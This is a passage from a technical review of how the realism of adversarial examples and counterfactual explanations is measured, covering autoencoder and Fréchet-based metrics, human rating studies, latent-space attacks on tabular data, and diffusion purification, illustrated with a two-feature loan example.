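By distance alone, the adversarial record looks more realistic than the genuine applicant at (2, 2). The local outlier factor correctly ranks the genuine applicant as more realistic, because that applicant is among high earners, who are all far apart, while the adversarial record lies beside a dense group. It still rejects the genuine applicant at (3, 3), who has no neighbours that are similarly far from the other records.

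An adversarial change to an image is usually much smaller than the distance between two photographs, so the altered image is about as far from its neighbours as the original was. A researcher should at least remove the original from any reference data that include it before measuring, because otherwise the distance to the nearest neighbour will be almost zero.

### Reconstruction error

Using reconstruction error as a measure of realism assumes that an autoencoder rebuilds realistic inputs more accurately than unrealistic ones. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) shows that this assumption fails because an autoencoder can perfectly reconstruct inputs far from all normal data.

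For example, the lender's one-number autoencoder, which averages the two incomes, reconstructs an applicant at (100, 100) without error, although nobody earns 100 standard deviations more than average. It reconstructs a real applicant at (1.06, 1.00) as (1.03, 1.03), with an error of 0.04. The error measures only the distance from the line, so it is the same wherever along the line an applicant falls.

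A common measure of realism for counterfactuals is IM1, the ratio of two autoencoders' reconstruction errors. Schut and colleagues used it as their realism score. In *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021) found that IM1 can give good scores to tiny, adversarial changes and that it depends on how easy each class is to reconstruct. In one case, they turned a handwritten 1 into a 7 and into a 0. The two results looked equally realistic, but the 7 scored twice as well.

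A related measure, IM2, compares how two autoencoders reconstruct the counterfactual, one trained on the target class and the other on all the data. It gave an almost black image a better score than a legible 8, probably because an empty image is easy to reconstruct. The scores also depend on how researchers scale the pixels. When Hvilshøj and colleagues changed the range from [−0.5, 0.5] to [0, 1] and retrained the autoencoders, one method's IM2 score rose almost ninefold for the same counterfactuals. Scores from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

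### Measures for whole sets

The FID is the most widely used version of the Fréchet distance, which compares the features that a network computes from a set of outputs and a set of real inputs. If the features have means μ₁ and μ₂ and covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂ in the two sets, the distance is

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

The formula uses only averages and covariances, so the score doesn't depend on which output came from which input. A generator that ignored its input and returned unrelated realistic pictures could get an excellent score. Small changes to many inputs also barely affect it. Suppose a program adds (−0.10, 0.12) to every applicant's record at the lender. The covariances stay the same, and the Fréchet distance, calculated directly on the two incomes, is only 0.024. Raising both incomes by 1 keeps the two figures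 consistent, but gives a distance of 2.

Precision measures how realistic the outputs are, and recall measures how varied they are. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) describes the usual method, which draws a ball around each real input, reaching as far as its k-th nearest real neighbour. Precision is the share of outputs that fall inside at least one of these balls. Recall is the share of real inputs that fall inside at least one ball built the same way around the outputs. Two later measures, density and coverage, also use the balls around real inputs. Density counts how many of these balls contain each output, and coverage is the share of them that contain at least one output.

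The ball around an isolated real input is very large. The richest of the lender's 1,000 applicants would be at about (2.3, 2.3), and the fifth-nearest neighbour would be about 0.7 away, which sets the ball's radius. An output at (1.9, 2.6) falls inside that ball and counts as realistic, although it is ten standard deviations off the line.

*The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026) tested such measures on sets containing only real photographs. Adding more photographs should improve the measured variety, but scores based on these balls did not respond correctly. The tests also showed that a low FID is not enough evidence that a model has learned the full data distribution. *Position* (2025) ran simple sanity checks on existing measures of realism and variety, and every measure failed many of them.

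### Asking a second classifier

Another automatic check is to run a different classifier on the output. Adversarial changes are often specific to one classifier, so many of them should not fool a second one. Hvilshøj and colleagues use the term "oracle score" for the rate at which the two classifiers agree. The table compares this score with the Fréchet distance for three ways of generating counterfactuals.

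| Method | Digits: Fréchet distance | Digits: oracle score | Faces: Fréchet distance | Faces: oracle score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter's search | 24.9 | 48% | 205.6 | 83% |
| Gradient search guided by an autoencoder | 173.8 | 39% | 484.1 | 33% |
| Reversible generative network | 37.9 | 92% | 98.4 | 90% |

The generative network made the most convincing images of both kinds. On digits, however, Wachter's search had the better Fréchet distance, having barely changed the images. The generative network had the best oracle score on both datasets, but this score also depends on the second classifier. With the other pixel range and a retrained classifier, the score for Wachter's digits was 73% instead of 48%. Väth and colleagues use a committee of several classifiers, which should reduce this dependence, and call the result a cheap but imperfect substitute for human judgement. The check still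 misses adversarial changes that fool all the classifiers.

When images have several labels, a researcher can train a classifier for each label and check which predictions change between the original image and its counterfactual. A counterfactual that adds makeup to a face may change the prediction for lipstick, but it shouldn't change the one for smiling. Hvilshøj and colleagues found that this check agreed well with what they saw in the images, though it can't detect changes to unlabeled features.

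### Whether people notice the changes

Fazlija and colleagues designed *SCOOTER* to test claims that people cannot see the changes made by newer adversarial attacks. They chose six attacks with no fixed limit on the change to each pixel. SemanticAdv, cAdv and NCF recolour an image, while DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA use diffusion models. They ran each attack on the same 2,966 ImageNet photographs to make a ResNet-50 misclassify them. The network had been adversarially trained against pixel changes of up to 4 on the 0-to-255 scale and classified all the original photographs correctly.

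A separate group of 50 to 74 people judged each attack, 346 in all. Participants first had to pass a colour-vision test and identify the edited picture in at least five of six pairs. Each person then rated 50 real and 50 adversarial photographs in random order, on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Six more pictures served as attention checks.

To show that an attack is unnoticeable, a researcher needs evidence that the two average ratings are nearly equal. An ordinary significance test can't provide this, since it may find no difference only because the study is too small. Equivalence testing instead starts by assuming that the true difference is larger than a chosen margin. With a margin of 0.2, the researcher runs two one-sided tests, one of the assumption that the difference is above +0.2 and one of the assumption that it is below −0.2. The ratings count as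 equivalent only if both tests reject their assumptions.

Suppose real photographs score 0.1 higher than altered ones. With a standard error of 0.1, an ordinary test finds no significant difference, but the equivalence test fails because the true difference could plausibly be as high as 0.1 + 1.645 × 0.1 ≈ 0.26, which is above the margin. If a larger study reduces the standard error to 0.03, the ordinary test finds a significant difference, but the upper limit falls to about 0.15 and the equivalence test succeeds. The larger study therefore shows that the difference is real but smaller than the margin.

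Fazlija and colleagues chose the margin of 0.2 by simulation. They repeatedly drew groups of 50 from the participants in the first three experiments, and found that the average rating of real photographs varied by up to about 0.2 in either direction. Their analysis also accounted for each person rating only some of the photographs.

All six attacks failed the test, as the table shows. The last column gives the Fréchet distance, calculated with features from a recent vision network.

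| Attack | Fooled the network | Rating of altered images | Rating of real images | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1,329 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 548 |
| NCF | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 147 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 696 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1,865 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 793 |

People's ratings of AdvPP's images came closest to their ratings of real photographs, but the gap of 1.11 points was still more than five times the margin. AdvPP also fooled the network least often. NCF fooled it most often, but its colours were so unnatural that people rated its images lowest. In a seventh experiment, 50 more people rated images from an attack prepared on other networks. These images scored −0.52 against 0.49 for real photographs, a gap similar to AdvPP's, but the attack fooled the network in only 3.6% of attempts.

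The average rating of the real photographs was never much above 1, and it was lowest in the AdvPP and ACA experiments. Participants in those two experiments also took about 23 minutes, compared with 18 or 19 in the others. The more convincing fakes evidently made participants doubt the real photographs too. A rating of an altered image therefore means little without the same people's ratings of real ones.

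### Why the automatic ranking was wrong

The automatic measures produced almost the opposite ranking. NCF had the best Fréchet distance, precision, recall and coverage, and came first when Fazlija and colleagues combined eight measures. Precision was at least 0.96 for every attack, so by that measure nearly all the altered images were realistic.

The number of images may be part of the explanation. The researchers scored only successful attacks, which left about 2,700 images for NCF and 240 for AdvPP. Small sets tend to have a higher Fréchet distance because they give poor estimates of the covariances. Apart from cAdv, the more images an attack had, the lower its Fréchet distance. The kernel distance, which also compares whole sets, has a standard estimate without this bias, and it ranked SemanticAdv and AdvPP ahead of NCF. The comparison doesn't show how well the Fréchet distance would do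 on sets of equal size. Scoring a set of 240 untouched photographs would have shown how much of AdvPP's score came from the size of its set.

Measures that compare each altered image with its original avoid this problem, but they did not do well either. Fazlija and colleagues tested 15 of them. The most consistent, TOPIQ, had a rank correlation of 0.46 with people's ratings for SemanticAdv, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation was only 0.10 for AdvPP and slightly negative for cAdv.

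The results come from one network, whose adversarial training forces attackers to make larger changes. The same attacks might fool an ordinary network with less visible changes. AdvPP's rating may also make the attack look better than it is, because it covers only the 8% of photographs on which the attack succeeded, and these may have needed the smallest changes.

Being unnoticed is also a stricter requirement than being plausible. Participants had to count greyscale pictures and pictures with social-media filters as modified, although people share such pictures every day. Unlike most viewers, they were also looking for signs of editing. An image that failed this test could therefore still be a plausible input. Participants did not say what each picture showed, so the study does not establish how many of the images kept their true label.

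### How people rate counterfactual explanations

A realistic counterfactual can still be a poor explanation. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) compared people's ratings of counterfactuals with seven automatic measures in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*. They generated counterfactuals for classifiers of edible and poisonous mushrooms, obesity levels and heart disease, using a method that searches near typical members of the target class. They chose 85 that varied widely on the measures.

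Each of 167 participants saw 12 counterfactuals, presented as tables with the changed features highlighted. They rated whether the prediction seemed accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. Each counterfactual received about 24 sets of ratings. The five ratings were correlated, so Liedeker and colleagues averaged them into one quality score.

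Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score, which is the distance to the nearest other class divided by the distance to the predicted class, had a significant correlation with quality (0.31). The other six measures had correlations below 0.1 in absolute value. These measures included the oracle score and the average distance to the five nearest training records, which is the most direct measure of closeness to the data.

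The relationships also differed between datasets. For mushrooms, the number and size of the changes, the distance to real records and the variety of changed features correlated negatively with several ratings (−0.38 to −0.64). For obesity, most correlations were positive, and for heart disease none were significant. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred small changes for mushrooms and fuller explanations for obesity. However, the rating scale they describe runs from 1 ("definitely yes") to 4 ("definitely no"). Unless they reversed it before the analysis, the correlations support the opposite conclusion. Either way, no measure predicted the ratings consistently.

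Combining the measures helped little. Liedeker and colleagues trained five kinds of model on every possible combination and tested them on counterfactuals left out of training. For satisfaction with the heart-disease explanations, the best combination explained 33% of the variation in ratings. But on average, every kind of model they report did worse than guessing the mean rating.

These results are good evidence against a strong, general link between the measures and people's opinions, but they can't rule out a weaker one. With only 25 or 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more. The average quality scores also varied little, which makes any correlation harder to find. All the counterfactuals came from one method. The participants were not experts and may not have known which combinations of mushroom features occur in nature.

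CounterEval collects ratings from 206 people and gives some idea of what people value in counterfactual explanations. Each person rated 30 written counterfactuals on overall satisfaction and seven other qualities. In one scenario, a 31-year-old woman who works 20 hours a week would need a bachelor's degree to earn an above-average salary. The researchers based the scenarios on the output of existing methods, but edited some to cover a wider range of quality.

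In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025) analysed ratings from the 196 people who passed the quality checks. The seven qualities together explained about 76% of the variation in satisfaction. The strongest predictors were feasibility (whether a person could realistically make the change) and trust that the change would bring the promised result. Each extra point on either six-point scale was associated with about 0.36 more points of satisfaction. The other five qualities alone explained 58% of the variation.

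The 76% is not directly comparable with Liedeker and colleagues' 33%, because Domnich and colleagues predicted one of a person's opinions from that person's other opinions. Someone who likes an explanation may rate it highly on every quality, and the strong correlations between most of the qualities suggest that this happened. Still, the importance of feasibility fits the reasoning behind FACE, which looks for changes that a person could make.

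People's approval of an explanation also doesn't show that it is faithful to the model. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, notes that plausibility to people and faithfulness to the model need not correlate. If an explanation looks wrong, a person can't tell whether the explanation method or the classifier is at fault.

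### A checking procedure

These findings suggest a procedure for checking a set of outputs:

1. Choose a measure of realism that does not use the model that generated the outputs.
2. Add untouched real inputs to the set, along with inputs that the generative model has only reconstructed.
3. Remove all information about where each input came from, and shuffle them.
4. Ask several people what each input shows, and separately how natural it looks.
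5. Record all the results for each input, and count those that pass every check.

A search that maximises density under a model will do well when the same model scores its outputs, as PPCEF did. Scoring with a second model of the same type removes only part of this advantage, because the two models may share weaknesses. *CEL* (2026), a benchmark for counterfactual methods, measures plausibility as density under a normalizing flow, which may favour methods that also rely on a flow. It is useful to add a different kind of measure, such as the local outlier factor, which should compare the outputs with real records that the search did not use.

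The two kinds of control help identify why people reject or mislabel outputs. Real inputs show how often people do this with something genuine. Reconstructions go through the encoder and decoder, or have noise added and removed, without influence from the classifier. If people find reconstructions as unnatural as the final outputs, the generative model is the cause. If the reconstructions look natural and the outputs don't, the search is the cause. For the Fréchet distance and similar measures, each control set must contain as many inputs as the set of outputs.

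Blind labelling is necessary because someone who knows the intended class may see it in an ambiguous picture. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) removed the classifier's answers and all other information about each image's origin before two people judged it. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) also reported how well people agreed and let them answer "unsure", since forcing a choice would hide the cases where nobody can tell the true label. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) used 364 human judges instead of automatic validators, because validators only test whether an input resembles the training data, not whether its label has changed. Judges of tabular data need to know the subject, and explicit rules can catch contradictions they overlook.

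When human ratings are too expensive for every input, a vision-language model can screen the inputs first. Fazlija and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same task as their participants. Using it to rate every photograph for one attack would cost about $4.90, compared with £215 for a human study. The model recognised 96% of the real photographs and flagged at least 88% of the altered images from four attacks. It was least reliable on the most convincing images, flagging only 61% of those from ACA and 29% of those from AdvPP.

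Separate averages can't show whether the same outputs pass all the checks. Suppose two methods each make 100 attempts, and for each method 50 outputs fool the classifier and 50 look natural. One method may have produced 50 outputs that do both, and the other none. Counting the outputs that pass every check reveals this difference. For tabular data, the in-distribution success rate is a partial version of this count, because it includes only successful attacks that stay within the data distribution.

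It also helps to report how many attempts each confirmed example took. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* found that keeping latent codes closer to their average raised the share of handwritten digits that people accepted from 44% to 80%. Adapting this limit to each starting code reduced the number of starting codes needed per confirmed example to about 11, from 42 with no limit.

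## Recognising a poorly estimated manifold

An output can fail those checks because of a small error in the estimated manifold rather than because of the classifier. Suppose the lender's one-number decoder still produces a straight line through (0, 0), but the line tilts a few degrees from the true one, x₂ = x₁. The direction of the tilt matters because the classifier's score, −4x₁ + 5x₂ − 1, rises steeply as banked income rises above declared income. The table shows where a search along the estimated line from the applicant at (0, 0) reaches approval.

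| Tilt of the estimated line | First approval (declared, banked) | Distance moved | Standard deviations off the true line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° towards the steep direction | (0.51, 0.61) | 0.79 | 1.4 |
| None | (1.00, 1.00) | 1.41 | 0 |
| 5° away from it | (5.12, 4.29) | 6.7 | 11.6 |
| 10° away from it | (−2.00, −1.40) | 2.4 | 8.5 |

With the first tilt, the search returns someone whose record looks ordinary but whose income is only about 0.56, so approving them is a mistake. With a 5-degree tilt the other way, the counterfactual is nearly five times as far away as it should be, so the classifier's decision seems much harder to change than it is. At about 6.3 degrees, the estimated line runs parallel to the decision boundary and contains no counterfactual. Beyond that, the score rises in the opposite direction, and the applicant is advised to earn less.

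These errors barely change the overall fit. The true line accounts for 99.75% of the variance in the two income figures, and a line tilted by 5 degrees still accounts for 99.0%.

A search also exploits the errors that lead towards the classifier's steep directions, even if those errors are rare and hardly affect random samples. The score rises by 0.71 per unit of distance along the true line, by 1.26 along the line tilted towards the steep direction, and by 0.15 along the line tilted 5 degrees away. A decoder with many latent numbers has many directions, each slightly wrong, and the search follows those in which the score rises fastest.

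### A latent attack on tabular data

In *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, He, Stevens and colleagues (2025) show how much a latent search depends on the generative model. They built a VAE for records that mix numbers with categories such as occupation. The encoder turns each category into a list of numbers and combines these with the numerical features in a latent code of 8 or 16 numbers. The decoder outputs a value for each numerical feature and a probability for each category, and the most probable category goes into the new record. During training, a small classifier also predicts the label from the code, which helps keep the classes apart.

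The attack encodes a record as z and looks for a change δ to the code that minimises

λ · max(Z_y − Z_other, 0) + ‖δ‖²

where Z_y is the attacked classifier's logit for the true class and Z_other is its highest logit for any other class, both computed on the decoded record. The first term reaches zero when the decision changes, and the second keeps the change small. The search takes up to 300 gradient steps.

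He and colleagues tested attacks on six datasets and three classifiers: an ordinary neural network, a decision tree with gradual instead of all-or-nothing branches, and a TabTransformer, which uses a transformer to relate a table's columns to each other. For comparison, they changed the features directly with two standard attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every feature once in the direction that raises the loss, and projected gradient descent (PGD) takes ten smaller steps. They also adapted two latent attacks from work on images.

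Here, a result is an outlier if its latent code is too far from the codes of the training records. The in-distribution success rate is the success rate multiplied by the share of results that aren't outliers. The table gives both rates for the ordinary neural network.

| Data | Records | Categories rebuilt correctly | FGSM: success | FGSM: in-distribution | VAE attack: success | VAE attack: in-distribution |
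|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (incomes) | 30,162 | 98.6% | 95.8% | 20.8% | 51.0% | 42.6% |
| Phishing websites | 11,430 | 95.5% | 94.6% | 0% | 98.0% | 80.6% |
| German credit | 1,000 | 73.9% | 98.7% | 21.7% | 9.4% | 9.4% |
| Electricity prices | 45,312 | 99.9% | 59.6% | 59.6% | 80.2% | 77.8% |
| Pen-drawn digits | 10,992 | no categories | 77.0% | 77.0% | 90.8% | 85.8% |
| Forest cover | 581,012 | over 99.9% | 92.4% | 0% | 88.7% | 56.7% |

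On Adult, FGSM fooled the network almost twice as often as the VAE attack, but the VAE attack did better after the correction for outliers. One of the two latent attacks adapted from images did better still, with an in-distribution rate of 50.0%. On the pen-drawn digits with the decision tree, PGD, a direct attack, beat the VAE attack, with a rate of 84.8% compared with 51.4%.

The clearest failure is on the German credit dataset. None of the three latent attacks succeeded more than 18.1% of the time on any of the classifiers, whereas the direct attacks succeeded between 88% and 100% of the time. He et al. attribute this to the dataset being too small to train the VAE well. Someone who had run only the latent attacks might have concluded that the credit classifiers were robust.

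The attack produced atypical results even where the VAE reconstructed the data well. The VAE reconstructed the forest records very accurately, but between 27% and 36% of the attack's results on them were outliers.

The number of features changed may also reflect the VAE's errors. On Adult, the attack on the neural network changed 4.7 of the 12 features on average. He and colleagues tried to reduce this by penalising the total change, but the average fell only to about 4.6, and the success rate dropped from 51% to 29%. They attribute the result to the latent code, in which each number affects several features. However, Adult has four numerical features, and a VAE almost never reproduces a number exactly. If any numerical difference counts as a change, reconstruction alone could account for most of the 4.7.

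### Problems with the outlier test

The outlier test relies on the VAE it is supposed to check. It examines only the code z + δ, not the decoded record, so a decoder that turned ordinary codes into nonsense would pass. On German credit, the test found no outliers among the VAE attack's results against the neural network, although the VAE got about a quarter of the categories wrong.

The test also favours an attack that penalises the size of δ. When He and colleagues ran PGD in the latent space of the same VAE, 79.4% of its results on Adult were outliers, compared with 78.2% for PGD on the features themselves. Their own attack therefore had a low outlier rate because it limited the search, not just because it used the decoder.

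The threshold in the published formula appears to be wrong. The test uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how many standard deviations a code is from the centre of the training codes, allowing for correlations. If the codes follow a normal distribution with k dimensions, the square of this distance follows a chi-squared distribution. For 16 dimensions, 95% of genuine codes have a squared distance below 26.3, so the threshold for the distance itself should be √26.3 ≈ 5.1. The formula compares the unsquared distance with 26.3. A typical genuine code is about 4 from the centre, so a test that followed the formula would accept codes several times further out than almost any genuine code.

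Some results suggest that the calculations may have used the printed formula. A correct test should flag about 5% of genuine records, or 25 in 500. On the electricity data, the paper's test flagged none of the 500 records that FGSM had altered, for any classifier. Codes that don't follow a normal distribution could also produce this result. Anyone reusing the outlier rates should first check which threshold produced them.

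The in-distribution success rate has a further problem. It multiplies two rates, which gives the share of results that pass both tests only if the two are independent. On Adult, 51.0% of the VAE attack's results succeeded and 16.5% were outliers, so the share that succeeded without being outliers could be anywhere from 34.5% to 51.0%. It is probably towards the lower end, since changing a decision tends to require a larger move. The corresponding range for FGSM is 17.6% to 21.8%, so the VAE attack does better on Adult even if the two rates are not independent. That might change with a corrected threshold or a test that used a different model.

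### Gaps between clusters

A generative model can also fail because its latent space has the wrong shape. Most VAEs and GANs draw their codes from a single Gaussian, so their latent space is connected. A continuous decoder maps a connected space to a connected set of outputs. If the real data form two separate clusters, some codes must therefore decode to points between them.

Jang, Jha and Jha (2019) studied this mismatch in *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses*. Their theorem concerns a generator whose codes come from a mixture of normal distributions, where the mixture has fewer distributions than the data has separate pieces. If the pieces are far enough apart relative to the noise, the theorem states that the region where the generator's density exceeds a certain threshold has a different number of pieces from the region where the data's density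 exceeds it. They infer that the generator gives some unrealistic point a density above the threshold.

This conclusion seems too strong without a further condition. In one dimension, a continuous function can turn a single normal distribution exactly into one with two peaks by stretching a narrow range of codes across the gap between them, so that the density there is as low as it should be. But a continuous decoder must still map some codes to points in the gap. Random samples may almost never land there, but a search that gradually changes the code to move from one peak to the other has to pass through.

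A counterfactual search is also likely to stop in the gap. Suppose the lender's applicants had incomes either below 0.5 or above 1.5, with nobody in between. The decision boundary crosses the line at (1, 1), in the middle of the gap. A search along the line from (0, 0) would return that point, which resembles no applicant, even though the estimated line is exactly right. The search would have to continue to at least (1.5, 1.5) to find a plausible applicant.

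Jang and colleagues observed the problem in trained models. They fitted normalizing flows to three sets of points in a plane, shaped like two crescents, three spiral arms and two concentric circles. For each set, they trained one flow with one fewer latent cluster than there were classes, and another that had a cluster for each class and learned to match clusters to classes. The flows with too few clusters had high-density regions that contained bridges between the classes, while the other flows' high-density regions were generally separate.

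They then tested how well each flow could project a point back to the data. They moved points 0.2 away from the true curves, at right angles, and searched for the flow's nearest output. The table shows the average distance between that output and the original point.

| Data | Too few latent clusters | One latent cluster per class |
|---|---|---|
| Crescents | 0.647 | 0.148 |
| Spirals | 1.523 | 0.443 |
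| Circles | 0.699 | 0.180 |

With too few clusters, projection left every set of points much further from the originals than the initial 0.2. Even with matched clusters, projection made the spirals worse. Part of the improvement came from better starting points, because the matched version began a separate search in each cluster. When Jang and colleagues gave both versions the same number of starting points in a further experiment, the matched version still corrected a badly trained classifier's decision boundaries more accurately.

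Counting the clusters doesn't solve mismatches caused by circular features, such as the hour of the day or the angle of an object. According to *Constructing VAE Latent Spaces with Prescribed Topology* (2026), an ordinary VAE may arrange the codes for such data in a ring around the origin, but its training keeps pulling them towards the empty centre. A search that moves straight across the ring would then pass through codes that correspond to no real data. The paper proposes drawing the codes from a distribution with the same shape as the data, such as one defined on a circle.

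### Gaps over rare groups

An estimate can be good for most of the data but useless for a small group. Training minimises an average error, so a group that makes up 1% of the records contributes little to it.

Suppose 10 of the lender's 1,000 applicants own businesses and leave part of their income in the company. They declare an income of 2, but their bank statements show 1. The one-number decoder reconstructs them as (1.5, 1.5), with an error of 0.71, nearly 18 times the average for everyone else. But the average error over all applicants rises only from 0.040 to 0.047. The classifier gives the owners' real records a score of −4 and their reconstructions a score of 0.5, so a latent search would report an immediate approval. The search could not produce a record like theirs, so it would miss any classifier error that affects only business owners.

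A dataset that seems to cover every case can still have such gaps. *A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces* (2026) fits a generative model to droplet shapes. Its eight input settings were sampled fairly evenly, but two clusters of shapes had only eight members each. According to the study, a model that generates shapes there is extrapolating, even though the sampling nominally covered those settings.

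### Whether denoising restores the original

A diffusion model can also serve as an estimated manifold. Adversarial purification, a defence against attacks, adds noise to an image and then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise before classification. A common explanation for why this works is that denoising moves an attacked image back towards the original.

Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, tested this explanation and found the opposite. They attacked CIFAR-10 photographs by changing each colour value by at most 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. After they purified the attacked images with a standard diffusion model, the average distance from the original rose from 1.08 to 3.64, measured on pixel values between 0 and 1, and structural similarity fell from 0.965 to 0.796. The distance also increased with other attacks, with two other ways of running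 the model and on ImageNet.

Most of the movement during purification came from the model's own random noise. When Liu and Wei purified the same image with different noise, the directions it moved in had an average correlation of only 0.22. When they fixed the noise and varied the image slightly, the correlation was 0.93. With fixed noise, a group of altered images started about 1.00 from their centre and ended only 0.24 from it. The model had drawn them together around a purified version of the original image rather than the original itself.

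The lender's data behave similarly. With noise of standard deviation 0.3, denoising brings the adversarial example at (−0.10, 0.12) back to the line, as before. But if the model draws a plausible record instead of an average one, the result is typically about 0.4 from the applicant at (0, 0), compared with 0.156 before purification, because the noise has also moved it along the line. The true label can change too: an applicant with an income of 0.9 would not repay, but about 27% of the purified versions would have incomes above 1. *NADD* (2026) likewise points out that an influential theorem on diffusion purification does not guarantee that the result keeps its original class.

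Liu and Wei also measured how much protection purification provides. Under an ordinary PGD attack, the classifier got 71.9% of the purified images right. This fell to 23.7% when the attack used the same random noise as the test. An attacker wouldn't normally know the noise, but the second figure better measures the protection from denoising itself, because the rest came from the attacker's difficulty in finding the right direction. The remaining protection grew as purification compressed small changes more. With more noise, the share of a small random change's length that survived fell from 55% to 20%, and accuracy under attack rose from 0.1% to 35.3%.

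Their analysis of a simplified model agrees with the earlier lender calculation, in which denoising mainly removed movement off the line. Purification would therefore do little to remove an on-manifold adversarial example. Surviving purification is some evidence that an adversarial example lies near the estimated manifold, but the purified image may show something different from the original.

Other studies differ over how much realism helps. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) argues that several existing methods disrupt an image's content too much. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) found that realism helped when images were compressed and reconstructed instead of purified with diffusion. Under attacks tailored to the defence, with changes of up to 4 on the 0-to-255 scale, making the reconstructions more realistic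 raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 26.7% to 39.0% with one compression model and from 16.3% to 34.5% with another. The compression models use no random noise, so randomness can't explain the difference.

Realistic compression models can fill in detail lost in compression with plausible substitutes, such as the texture of leaves. Räber and colleagues suggest that this detail helps obscure the attacker's changes. Their result is compatible with Liu and Wei's because a reconstruction can be realistic and resist attack without matching the original. The protection was limited, however, and with changes of up to 16, accuracy was below 8% even for the realistic versions.

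Part of the difference between a counterfactual image and the original may come from the random noise used to generate it. To check this, a developer can rerun the procedure with the same noise but without guidance from the classifier. Features that appear in both results don't explain the classifier's decision.

### Symptoms, tests and remedies

The most direct test is to refit the estimated manifold and repeat the search. A developer can train several generative models on different random halves of the data, search from the same input with each, and compare the results. If the lender's refitted lines tilted by up to 5 degrees either way, the counterfactuals would lie between 0.79 and 6.7 from the applicant. The estimate would then be too uncertain for the search, even though every line fitted the data well.

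Agreement between models is weaker evidence, because the models may share an error. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, prepared attacks using one fast diffusion purifier and tried them on eight others, which relied on blurring, image compression or diffusion. The attacks succeeded 80.4% of the time on average, with changes of up to 4 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. All the tests used the same classifier, which may also explain some of this success. But if such different methods can fail on the same images, two VAEs that differ only in their random starting weights are not independent checks.

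The next table lists other symptoms and what a developer can do about them.

| Symptom | Possible cause | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small change to the code makes the output jump | A gap between clusters | Decode equal steps between the codes of two real inputs | Give each cluster its own latent component and search each one |
| Reconstruction is poor for one group | Too few examples of that group | Measure the error for each group on records kept out of training | Collect more examples, or fit a separate model |
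| Results have codes unlike those of real inputs | The search has entered a region without training data | Compare the results' codes with those of new real inputs | Limit the code, or penalise unreliable regions |
| The same input gives very different results on each run | Random noise in the generative model | Repeat the search with the noise fixed | Compare each result with an unguided run that uses the same noise |

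The droplet study used a test for gaps that doesn't require looking at individual outputs. It linked each of 20,000 latent codes to its 15 nearest neighbours and counted the groups that had no links between them. It then checked whether each group contained only one of two kinds of shape. An ordinary autoencoder was the only model whose largest group mixed the two. In a mixed group, a search can move from one kind of shape to the other through nearby codes, even though the shapes themselves are far apart.

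Several methods keep a latent search away from regions where the decoder is unreliable. *Improving black-box optimization in VAE latent space using decoder uncertainty* (2021) estimates the decoder's uncertainty about each candidate and excludes those with high uncertainty. Ronen, Humayun and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating over-exploration in latent space optimization using LES*, add a score based on the decoder's own approximation of the data distribution. The score works with an existing VAE, without further training or the original data. In their tests with 22 VAEs on five tasks, it always improved the quality of the solutions. But both methods rely on the decoder's own outputs, so they can miss errors where the decoder is confident, just as flexible density models can give high likelihoods to images unlike their training data.

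Distances between codes can also make a search less reliable, because equal steps in latent space may change the output by very different amounts. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) therefore corrects the geometry of the latent space before searching for counterfactuals. This should help the search follow a better route over the estimated manifold, but it still can't reach inputs that the decoder can't produce.

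The choice of generative model also matters, and a single measure of quality can be misleading. He and colleagues compared a VAE with a GAN and found that, on Adult, the VAE reconstructed 99% of the categories correctly and the GAN only 12%. On the phishing data, the GAN captured only 45% of the variance in the numerical features, compared with 83% for the VAE, yet classifiers trained on the GAN's reconstructions lost almost no accuracy. The reconstructions kept the information needed to predict the label but lost much of the rest of the record. For a dataset as small as German credit, searching among real records or restricting the search with explicit rules may be safer than a latent search.

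### When a search finds no errors

If a constrained search finds no errors, the classifier may be robust, or the generative model may be too narrow to produce the inputs that the classifier gets wrong. An unconstrained search from the same inputs helps to tell these apart. If that search causes errors only with large changes, the classifier is more likely to be robust. If it finds errors easily, the classifier is not robust to arbitrary changes, and the next step is to check whether those errors are realistic, without using the generative model. Any realistic errors show that the constrained search missed something, but if all of them are unrealistic, the constraint may be working properly.

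Real inputs that the classifier gets wrong provide a more direct test of the generative model. The developer encodes and decodes each one and checks whether the classifier is still wrong. For example, the lender's classifier wrongly approves the applicant at (0.85, 0.90) but correctly refuses the one-number decoder's reconstruction at (0.875, 0.875). If reconstruction removes many known errors in this way, the generative model is too narrow to find others like them.

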